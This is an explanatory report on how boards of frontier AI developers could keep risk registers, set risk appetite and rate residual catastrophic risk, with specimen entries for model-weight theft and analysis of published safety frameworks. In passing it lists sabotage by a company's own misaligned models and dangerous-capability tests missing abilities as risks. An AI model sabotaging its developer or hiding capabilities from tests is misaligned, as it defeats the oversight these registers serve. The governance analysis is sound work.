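# Risk registers, risk appetite and target ratings on the boards of frontier AI companies

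## What a board risk register is, and what AI companies show of theirs

A board risk register is a list, kept by a company's directors, of the most serious risks the company faces. For each risk, it records a judgement of how serious the risk is now and how far the company plans to reduce it. Banks, hospitals, oil companies and government departments have used such lists for decades. A frontier AI developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to include catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large harm such as mass deaths or enormous economic damage.

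The invented line below shows how a register works, using a risk that developers acknowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in 2026 that state-sponsored attackers or its own insiders might gain access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and remove the developer's safeguards.

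| Column | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the company's most capable model |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
| Inherent rating | Very high |
| Residual rating | High |
| Target rating | Medium, by 30 June 2027 |
| Trend | ↑ (rising since last quarter) |
| Appetite | Minimal; tolerance no higher than medium |
| Actions | Cut the number of staff who can read the weights from 40 to 10 by March (head of infrastructure); hire an outside team to attempt a theft in April (chief information security officer) |

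The risk owner is the person answerable for managing the risk. It should be one person, not a committee, so that directors know whom to question. Inherent risk is the level of risk before counting any safeguards, which are measures that lower the likelihood or the harm (risk managers call them controls). This level is somewhat hypothetical, since no developer leaves its model weights unguarded, but comparing it with the rating after safeguards shows how much the company claims they lower the risk, here from "very high" to "high". If the safeguards turn out to be worse than believed, the risk goes back to the inherent rating.

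Residual risk is the risk that remains with the present safeguards in place, not counting planned ones. The target rating is the level to which the company plans to bring the risk by a stated date. The trend arrow shows the direction since the last report, and it can point upwards even when no safeguard has weakened, for example because a more capable model is worth more to a thief. Risk appetite is the board's statement of how much risk of a given kind it will accept in pursuit of its aims, and risk tolerance is the limit, ideally measurable, beyond which it will not accept the risk. The entry then lists the actions planned to reach the target, with the people responsible and the dates.

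Readers learn most from a register by comparing its columns. In the specimen, the residual rating is above the tolerance, so the company is currently carrying a risk that its board has called unacceptable. The directors can demand faster work or have the company do less of whatever creates the risk. If they do neither until June 2027, they are accepting more risk than their written appetite allows.

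Below the board's register are the longer working registers that individual teams keep. The security team's will have entries for unpatched servers, contractors' laptops and a supplier who still has a password, and the teams that test models or watch for misuse will have their own. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a working register that covers every identified risk, includes measured indicators in each entry and keeps all employees up to date. The board's register is much shorter. It holds the few risks that could end the company or cause mass harm, and a risk is added when it becomes that serious. Where to set that threshold is partly a matter of choice. The UK's National Risk Register counts an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to a report on safety frameworks by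 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The bar in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is higher and vaguer, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a board that adopted this wording could leave out a disaster that the British government would call catastrophic.

### Where the practice comes from

The general template is ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, published in 2009 and revised in 2018. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the standard's process into stages: set the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse their likelihood and consequences, evaluate whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. Recording and reporting continue throughout, and the register is part of that record.

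Boards took risk more seriously after the 2008 financial crisis revealed that directors of several large banks had little idea how much risk their staff had taken on. Supervisors then pressed bank boards to approve a written risk appetite and compare the bank's actual risk with it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, published principles for doing so in 2013. The British government's Orange Book, Treasury guidance for departments that dates from 2001, uses much the same vocabulary of inherent risk, residual risk and risk appetite.

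The register comes with a division of labour that internal auditors call the three lines model, in which the board oversees three groups. The managers who build and ship the product take the risks and are responsible for them. A separate risk function, usually under a chief risk officer, oversees these managers, sets the method for rating risks, and checks and challenges their ratings. Internal audit then examines whether both groups do what they report, and answers to the board's audit committee so that executives cannot suppress its findings. In the specimen line, the chief information security officer proposes "high", the risk function asks to see the results of the last attempted break-in, and the auditors check whether the number of staff who can read the weights really fell.

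Campos and colleagues propose nearly the same arrangement for AI developers under different names. They say the chief risk officer must not own any risks, because someone who makes the risky decisions has a conflict of interest in advising on them. Without such an officer, they argue, deadlines and performance are likely to take priority over safety. They also warn that risk management can quickly become "purely performative" if nobody independent audits it.

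The purpose of this arrangement is executive challenge, in which directors, risk officers or auditors with the standing to change a decision question the executives' ratings and plans. That standing matters most. Many people inside and outside an AI company may doubt a rating, but they are only commenting if the launch goes ahead whatever they find. A register helps by giving challengers specific ratings and targets to question. Executives can answer "Are we being careful enough?" with generalities, but "Why is this still high when you promised medium by June?" needs a specific answer. Such questions become more awkward as more money is at stake. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, legal experts told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt the share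 price, such as delaying a risky model.

### Why frontier AI is an awkward case

A board has to decide whether its risk ratings measure effects on the company's objectives or harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The choice of definition can reverse a rating. If stolen model weights helped someone make a pathogen, nearly all the dead would be strangers to the company, and most of the loss would never reach its accounts. Measured against the company's objectives, the resulting epidemic would be a fairly small risk if nobody could trace it back to the model. For catastrophic risks only the Guide 51 definition makes sense, and Ziosi and colleagues prefer it for frontier AI.

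Some developers have a legal reason to do the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose.

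Other companies' behaviour also complicates the rating. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe. That argument suits a company that would prefer not to pause, but whether or not it is right, a line about AI-assisted weapons has to specify whether it rates the company's own contribution or the danger from all models together. The line about theft of the company's model weights is simpler, because the company chose the machines that hold them.

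AI companies also have little history from which to estimate risk. A bank can estimate future bad loans from decades of past ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often start from how frequently components have failed, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist tend to come from asking experts. The past is an even worse guide to misuse, because attackers study the safeguards and adapt. "High" in the specimen line is therefore a judgement, and two honest people could easily differ by a grade. An executive with a launch date to meet could choose the milder rating, and a director would have no record of past losses to use in challenging it.

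A register that goes to the board every quarter may also describe a model the company has already replaced. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It warned in its prospectus that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The standards offer limited help here. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific ones predate general-purpose systems and assume a narrow product with a known use.

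An AI company's risk register can still be useful despite this, but its ratings deserve less trust than a bank's. The reasoning behind those ratings therefore matters more, as does who can dispute it.

### What the companies publish

A search found no board risk register published by a frontier developer, though it may have missed one, and boards may well keep registers in private. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the committee presumably reads a register or something similar. There are decent reasons to keep parts of a register secret. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could use the actions in the specimen line to work out where to attack. The case for withholding the ratings, the target and the date is weaker.

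Outsiders can see four kinds of document, each with part of what a board risk register contains. The table shows what each kind usually covers, though a particular company's document may cover more.

| Register column | Safety framework | Risk report | System card | Prospectus risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | At most one officer for the whole policy | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Inherent rating | Capability thresholds, no rating | Capabilities described | Test scores, sometimes a capability level | Missing |
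| Residual rating | Missing | Present, in words | Sometimes, in words | Missing |
| Target and date | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Trend | Missing | Changes in safeguards since the last report | Only by comparing successive cards | Missing |
| Appetite | Conditions for release, in words | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Actions | Safeguards due at each threshold | General next steps | Missing | Missing |

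A safety framework is a developer's published policy that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Most frameworks also include a test for whether a model past the threshold is safe enough to release. They describe what the company would do if a model became dangerous, but include very little about how large the risk is now.

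For the example risk, models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers in general have security roughly at SL4. On the research organisation RAND's scale, that grade describes a system likely to stop most standard operations by the most capable attackers. In the same row of the table, Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already has, and adds that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The table therefore gives a desirable level and a current minimum, but no date for getting from one to the other. Anthropic's forward plans are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which comes about as close as any of these documents to having a target column. Anthropic calls the goals there "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress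 on them in public.

Risk reports are the closest thing to a register. Anthropic introduced them as a requirement in its 2026 policy, to explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards fit together. The chapter on non-novel chemical and biological weapons in its February 2026 report covers the threat, the models concerned, their abilities and the safeguards, lists changes since the previous report, and ends with an overall assessment. In a report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic rates the risk as "Very low but not negligible", which is in effect a residual rating.

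The entries differ from those a board would choose, though. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the August 2026 report has 186 pages and three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Theft of weights is not one of them. The February chapter covers it indirectly, listing weight security as one of several safeguards against weapons misuse. A director who wanted to know how likely a theft is would have to look for the answer in discussions of other risks.

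A published rating can still be poorly supported. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim and described significant problems with its analytical rigour. This does not mean the risk is high. But a risk officer ought to raise this sort of objection before the rating goes to the board, and here it came from an outside reviewer with no vote on what the company does next.

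System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly report test results. A score on a dangerous-capability test is useful evidence for a risk rating. But each card describes one model at one moment, and the tests often change between cards, which makes trends hard to trace.

The prospectus is by far the longest of the substitutes for a risk register, and the least useful. By Boston 25 News's count, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. They include catastrophic misuse and models that act on their own, but they aren't ranked, and the company doesn't indicate which it thinks are likely. The harm they describe is to the investment, and a typical passage ends with an adverse effect on "our business".

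Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for leaving out the harm the products could do to everyone else, and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover it. He is right about this gap, which is widest for the largest harms, where the company's own losses are the smallest share of the total. He grants that a prospectus exists to warn investors. He also has a stake in this, because he created a rival public register of AI harms with 103 entries, and several of his examples (a doctor whose skills eroded, a person wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm) are far too small for a board's list of catastrophic risks.

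Outsiders have to guess more about risk appetite than about any other column in the register. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer explicitly stated what probability of a given harm it would tolerate. Developers set that level implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. The wording has since become more careful but not much more definite. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but its table of thresholds puts no number on "significantly".

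## Deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept

The appetite column of the specimen line reads "Minimal; tolerance no higher than medium". This limit has no force until the directors agree what "medium" means, and they need to agree before they see the residual ratings. If they see the ratings first, with a launch already scheduled, they will find it easy to call them acceptable, whatever they are.

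### Four ways to word a limit

AI companies word their limits in roughly four ways, and many policies mix them. The loosest is a general statement. Anthropic presents its recommendations to the industry as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the purpose of such policies as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". Nobody could show that a launch had broken such a limit. Finer grades of wording help only a little. Headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) call various dangers "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These phrases rank the dangers by likelihood, but a director would still want to know what odds each phrase stands for, and whether everyone who approved the report had the same odds in mind.

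A capability threshold limits risk only implicitly. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company requires certain safeguards only from that point, so it accepts whatever risk exists below the threshold and whatever risk remains above it despite the safeguards, without saying how large either is.

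Some capability thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year's work multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, so a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress. The threshold is quite precise, but it measures the speed of research, and somebody still has to judge how much danger that speed brings.

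A board can limit catastrophic risk by stating how severe an outcome must be and how often it would accept one, for example an event that kills 1,000 people no more than once in 10,000 years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) looked for such limits in the policies of 12 companies and found none. A few companies have specified only the severity. xAI's August 2025 framework refers to misuse causing "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", and OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but neither gives an acceptable probability. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would count under xAI's wording but probably not under OpenAI's.

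A relative limit compares the company with its rivals. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that another company already sells would not trigger it.

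### How SaferAI graded the companies

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has tried to measure how well the companies define these limits. It defines "risk tolerance" as the maximum risk a company will accept, so its grades also cover what a board would call risk appetite. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the July 2025 grades below. The last column comes from the later study of 12 companies by Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI.

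| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Tolerance in words | Scenarios with probabilities | Severity and probability both in numbers | Overall, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 24% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| xAI | 57% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 13% |

The average of the three middle columns makes up four-fifths of the July grade. xAI's average is just under 72%, which contributes 57 percentage points to its grade. The remaining fifth depends on whether the company consulted the public or regulators when setting its tolerance, and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries. All five companies scored zero on both.

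Meta did fairly well because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, but it scored zero for probabilities. xAI's score fell from 57% to 13%, probably in part because it replaced its draft framework in August 2025, between the two gradings. In the later study, its wording scored 50%, down from 90%, and the researchers found no stated tolerance for the risk of losing control of a model.

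In the later study, one researcher scored each policy on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two others checked the scores for consistency. They graded published text, which may be better or worse than the company's private practice. They also graded whether a company had made a commitment, with little regard to whether it was a good one, so a company could score highly by clearly stating a reckless tolerance. SaferAI staff helped write both the benchmark and one of the 12 policies, that of the Emirati company G42. The percentages therefore reflect SaferAI's idea of good practice. A different weighting would change them, but not the finding that no company states an acceptable probability of a given harm.

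SaferAI's study closed before Anthropic issued version 3 of its policy, so its scores don't cover the current wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does cover it, and advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". No company got more than a C+ in that index, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. That grade measures safety in general, across six categories, so comparing it with the 7% wouldn't show progress on tolerance.

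### Whether the limit should be a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a direct limit on risk a risk threshold and consider it more principled than a capability threshold. One practical advantage is that a board can compare very different risks. If the theft of model weights and sabotage by the company's own models are both rated "low", one risk may still be a hundred times greater than the other, and a director deciding how to allocate next year's budget could not tell this from the ratings.

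Numbers also make it harder to loosen a limit quietly. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework described a dangerous acceleration of AI research with a figure, for example double the 2020–2024 rate. The third replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues could identify this as a loss of precision because they had the earlier figure for comparison. If both versions had been vague, the company could have loosened its interpretation without changing the text.

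*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a harsher criticism. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they speak for themselves. They reviewed five companies' policies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and concluded that none stated how much residual risk it would accept or planned to estimate it. The companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those. The total risk also includes dangers nobody foresaw, abilities the tests missed and safeguards that failed unnoticed. They argue that a company that gives no estimate for these is in effect assuming they are small enough to ignore.

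Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. They reply that this lack of understanding doesn't justify the omission, though an estimate putting the chance of catastrophe from persuasion below some stated percentage would. They want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

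They also believe that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and they expect any honest estimate of the risk to embarrass the companies. A director who thinks they are far too gloomy can still accept their narrower point about omissions.

The main argument against numerical risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably than capability thresholds. Even if five developers ran for ten years without a catastrophe, that would be weak evidence that the annual risk for each was as low as 1 in 10,000. The chance of such a record would be 99.5% at that level of risk, but still about 60% if the risk were 1 in 100.

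A numerical limit can also be less definite than it looks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. But two teams may well agree on a model's score in a weapons test and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the yearly chance of an attack. An executive who needs a lower estimate can usually get one by changing an assumption. For example, assuming that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests instead of 95% cuts the estimated risk to a fifth if everything else stays the same.

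Anthropic takes roughly this side in its current policy. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be needed, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

These are good reasons to distrust numerical estimates, but they also apply to verbal ones. The executive who assumes the filter is 99% effective has at least written down an assumption that a risk officer can test, whereas someone who writes "very unlikely" may be making the same assumption without stating it. Giving a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000", also avoids much of the false precision, and a board can ask what would narrow it. Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute any figures the companies publish, and say that this is largely the point of publishing them.

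Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first sets a risk threshold, uses it to help set capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. If risk estimates improve, the company could use the risk threshold more directly. This seems right for a board, since a rough risk estimate is enough to check whether a set of safeguards is anywhere near adequate, but not to decide a release by itself.

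To apply a limit on catastrophic risk in practice, a board needs measurements. Risk managers pair a key risk indicator, which stands in for the level of a risk, with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. A model's score on a dangerous-capability test is one example of a key risk indicator. The board might decide that once a model passes a certain score on biology tasks, no more than 1% of attempts to get round its safeguards may succeed, and ask why that 1% limit would keep risk within the accepted level. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable limit like this for its safeguards against misuse, and none that had shown in advance how its pairs of thresholds kept risk below a stated tolerance. The companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk threshold needed to justify them.

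### A limit worked through

Suppose a board requires the company's models to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows what the directors would be committing to.

The register has six entries that could lead to such an event: theft of model weights, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by the company's own models, automated research, and mass persuasion. With probabilities this small the board can simply add them up, so an equal split allows each entry

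1/10,000 ÷ 6 = 1/60,000 a year.

An equal split is only a starting point. If the security team estimates theft at 1 in 20,000, that entry takes three times its share. The company could still meet the overall limit if each of the other five were at 1 in 100,000, because together they would add another 1 in 20,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. That would leave no room for a new risk. The directors would also have to watch for overlaps. For example, stealing a model to build a weapon belongs under two headings, but the company should count that path only once.

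The limit also needs a severity scale. A board that set only a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would be treating an event that kills 1,000 people as no less bad than one that kills a million. At that limit, the smaller event would kill an average of 0.1 people a year. Keeping the same average for the larger event would require a limit of 1 in 10 million a year.

Now suppose that five developers each adopt the 1-in-10,000 limit, run exactly at it for 20 years, and fail independently of one another. Together they have 100 developer-years, and the chance of at least one event is

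1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

So a limit that looks strict to one company's board exposes the public to about a 1% chance of at least one disaster over 20 years. Developers will not fail independently, because they use similar methods and the same trick may defeat several companies' safeguards at once. If each company's risk stays the same, this clustering makes it somewhat less likely that any disaster happens, but more likely that several happen together. Shared mistakes in the estimates are a bigger worry. If all five companies have underestimated their risk by a factor of ten, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years rises to about 9.5%.

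A safety margin allows for such errors. If the directors think an estimate could be ten times too low, they can require the estimate for each entry to be no higher than 1 in 600,000, instead of 1 in 60,000. For a capability threshold, the margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous score. If a model would be dangerous at 80% on some test, the company might apply stronger safeguards at 60%, in case the testers missed some of what the model could do.

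The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires such a margin. For each systemic risk (the Code's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models), a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, or other suitable criteria if tiers don't fit, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about where the risk comes from, how well the company has assessed it and how well the safeguards work. Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. The tiers may include risk estimates but don't have to, so a signatory could comply without stating a probability of harm.

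### When rivals set the baseline

The limit discussed so far applies to the company's own risk, regardless of what others do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline of this kind with a marginal one, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already possible. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive releases increases the existing risk by 10%, every developer can claim that its own contribution was small, even though the total risk has grown to about 2.6 times its original level.

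Some companies set conditions on relaxing their safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's 2025 policy, as the Forum summarises it, allowed this if a rival had released a similar model without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The confirmation matters most because it limits the total risk, not just the company's share of it. Several policies have since moved further towards the marginal baseline. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that some newer policies make action depend on what competitors do.

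Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. But its main commitment was to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic gave up that absolute standard in February 2026, along with its pledge to pause alone.

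Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both explicitly approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the relative argument, that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The Trust's members are independent of the company's managers and investors and hold no shares in it (Anthropic, 2026). They can also appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

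This is a real safeguard, because executives who want to use the argument that suits them best must put it to people with no financial stake in the answer, and the directors cannot later claim that they never saw it. But the two approvals are less independent than they look, since the Trust can choose most of the directors. Somebody also has to decide whether a report "relies heavily" on the argument, and the executives who want to proceed are well placed to frame the report some other way. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the approvals before it goes ahead.

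The clause as he describes it also does not limit the risk that the board and the Trust may approve. If rivals' models created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a company that increased that risk by a tenth would add 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit in the worked example. Each of the five developers could make the same argument about the other four. Stelling and colleagues describe how a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves.

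A board could take rivals into account and still keep an absolute limit on risk. It might let the company exceed its normal limit because of what rivals have released, but only up to a stated maximum, for a stated number of months, and with notice to regulators. Without a maximum, the least careful company in the industry ends up setting every company's risk appetite. With one, Anthropic's worry about leaving frontier AI to careless developers would be a reason for a bounded exception.

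### Who may accept risk for other people

In setting an appetite for catastrophic risk, an AI company's directors would be accepting a chance of death for people who may never have used its products, whereas much of the loss from a bank's bad loans falls on shareholders who chose to invest. According to Dastin and Kerber's *Qui contrôle l'IA puissante ?*, Anthropic has warned that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, and the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters.

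Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, partly agrees. It writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires inclusive public debate and "appropriate governance structures", but that developers can be open about their own thresholds in the meantime. Anthropic would ultimately like third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

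Potential benefits to people outside the company, such as new medicines or cheaper research, complicate this decision. Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", but the company makes that judgement itself and earns money when it concludes that they do. A favourable total can also obscure how benefits and harms are distributed, since the people who benefit from a model may not be those an attacker kills with it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the judgement, but the trust doesn't give the public a say because outsiders can't choose or remove the trustees.

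A board should fill in the appetite column without waiting for regulators to supply a number, since leaving it blank also accepts some level of risk. It can publish a provisional limit with its reasoning and ask regulators and independent experts to comment before the directors vote. It should also say that any stricter government limit will replace its own. These steps don't require better science. Yet all five companies scored zero for consultation on risk tolerance in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing better among the 12 they studied later, where Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums.

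## Writing an entry and rating the risk that remains

A limit such as "no higher than medium" restrains nobody if whoever writes the entry can choose the rating by feel. The entry has to show how its author reached the rating, in enough detail for a sceptical director to find the weakest step. Campos and colleagues suggest that an AI developer record six things for each risk:

- the owner
- the inherent and residual level of risk for the company's riskiest model
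- the key risk indicators (KRIs)
- the safeguards in place, with their key control indicators (KCIs)
- a mapping from KRIs to KCIs, which sets out how well the safeguards must work once a KRI reaches a given level, and how much risk should then remain
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources

The riskiest model may be one that no customer can use, because an unreleased model can still be stolen. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an internal model, Model 2, which the company had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A weaker model could also easily pose more risk than the most capable one if it has fewer safeguards. In its February report, Anthropic examined the danger of chemical and biological weapons of known types separately for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model,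 and for Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry but had lighter protections.

The mapping combines the other fields into a rule. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep its security at level 3 on RAND's scale, one level below SL4. The purpose is to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the test score and the security level determines the third. A company that cannot improve its security and will not accept more risk therefore has to limit what its models can do.

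A score of 60% means little until somebody connects it to harm. Campos and colleagues propose surveying experts in repeated rounds about which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. The tasks the experts pick become the indicator. This is slow and depends on the experts' judgment, but a director can at least ask them why they chose 60%.

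A board needs to see a target, a trend and the author's confidence, but the six fields have no place for them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a trend in a shorter, fictional register meant to show auditors how to choose what to examine.

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse a model's hacking abilities for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | ↑ | Q4 2025 |
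| A state steals model weights and gains unrestricted use of the model | 15 | → | Q3 2025 |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | 8 | → | – |
| A dangerous-capability test misses an important ability | 10 | ↑ | – |
| A model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 | ↑ | – |

This table shows directors that three of the five risks are getting worse, but they would struggle to make decisions with it. Cyberattack, theft and weapons are all rated 15, so the ratings give no reason to spend the next million dollars on one of them before the others. Each risk has only one rating, so directors can't tell how much the company thinks its safeguards achieve. The weapons entry has a rising arrow but no date of assessment, so they can't tell what it has risen from. Even the dated entries may be out of date, since Gomez and colleagues note that major models come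 out roughly every 110 days.

### The weight-theft entry in full

The board needs a scale to score the example entry about a foreign intelligence service. Suppose it rates likelihood and severity on five-point scales and multiplies the two ratings.

| Level | Likelihood (chance in a year) | Severity (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | None |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | 11 to 100 |
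| 4 | 20% to 50% | 101 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 50% | More than 1,000 |

Scores up to 6 count as low, 8 to 12 as medium, 15 and 16 as high, and 20 and 25 as very high. The grid produces no other scores. The full entry might read as follows, with every figure invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the company's most capable model |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
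| Riskiest model | The newest internal model, not yet on sale |
| Cause | The service wants a model it cannot buy or build, and can bribe an employee or hack a supplier |
| Event | Someone copies the weights to a machine outside the company's control |
| Consequence | The service removes the model's safeguards and uses it for cyberattacks or weapons research, or loses it to somebody who does; the worst credible case is more than 1,000 deaths |
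| Inherent rating | 4 × 5 = 20, very high |
| Safeguards and evidence | A second person must approve access to the weights: testers got round this in 8 of 20 attempts. A cap limits how fast data can leave the servers: 6 of 20. An alarm reports unusual access: 5 of 20. Testers started from an ordinary employee's account |
| KRI | Share of the hardest hacking tests that the model passes: 66% |
| KCI | Share of full simulated thefts that succeed: not yet measured |
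| Mapping | Once the KRI passes 60%, no more than 1 in 20 simulated thefts may succeed |
| Residual rating | 3 × 5 = 15, high |
| Confidence | Low: the yearly chance of theft is about 11%, but could be anywhere from 2.5% to 31% |
| Actions | Cut the number of staff who can read the weights from 40 to 10 by March (head of infrastructure); hire an outside team to attempt a theft in April (chief information security officer) |

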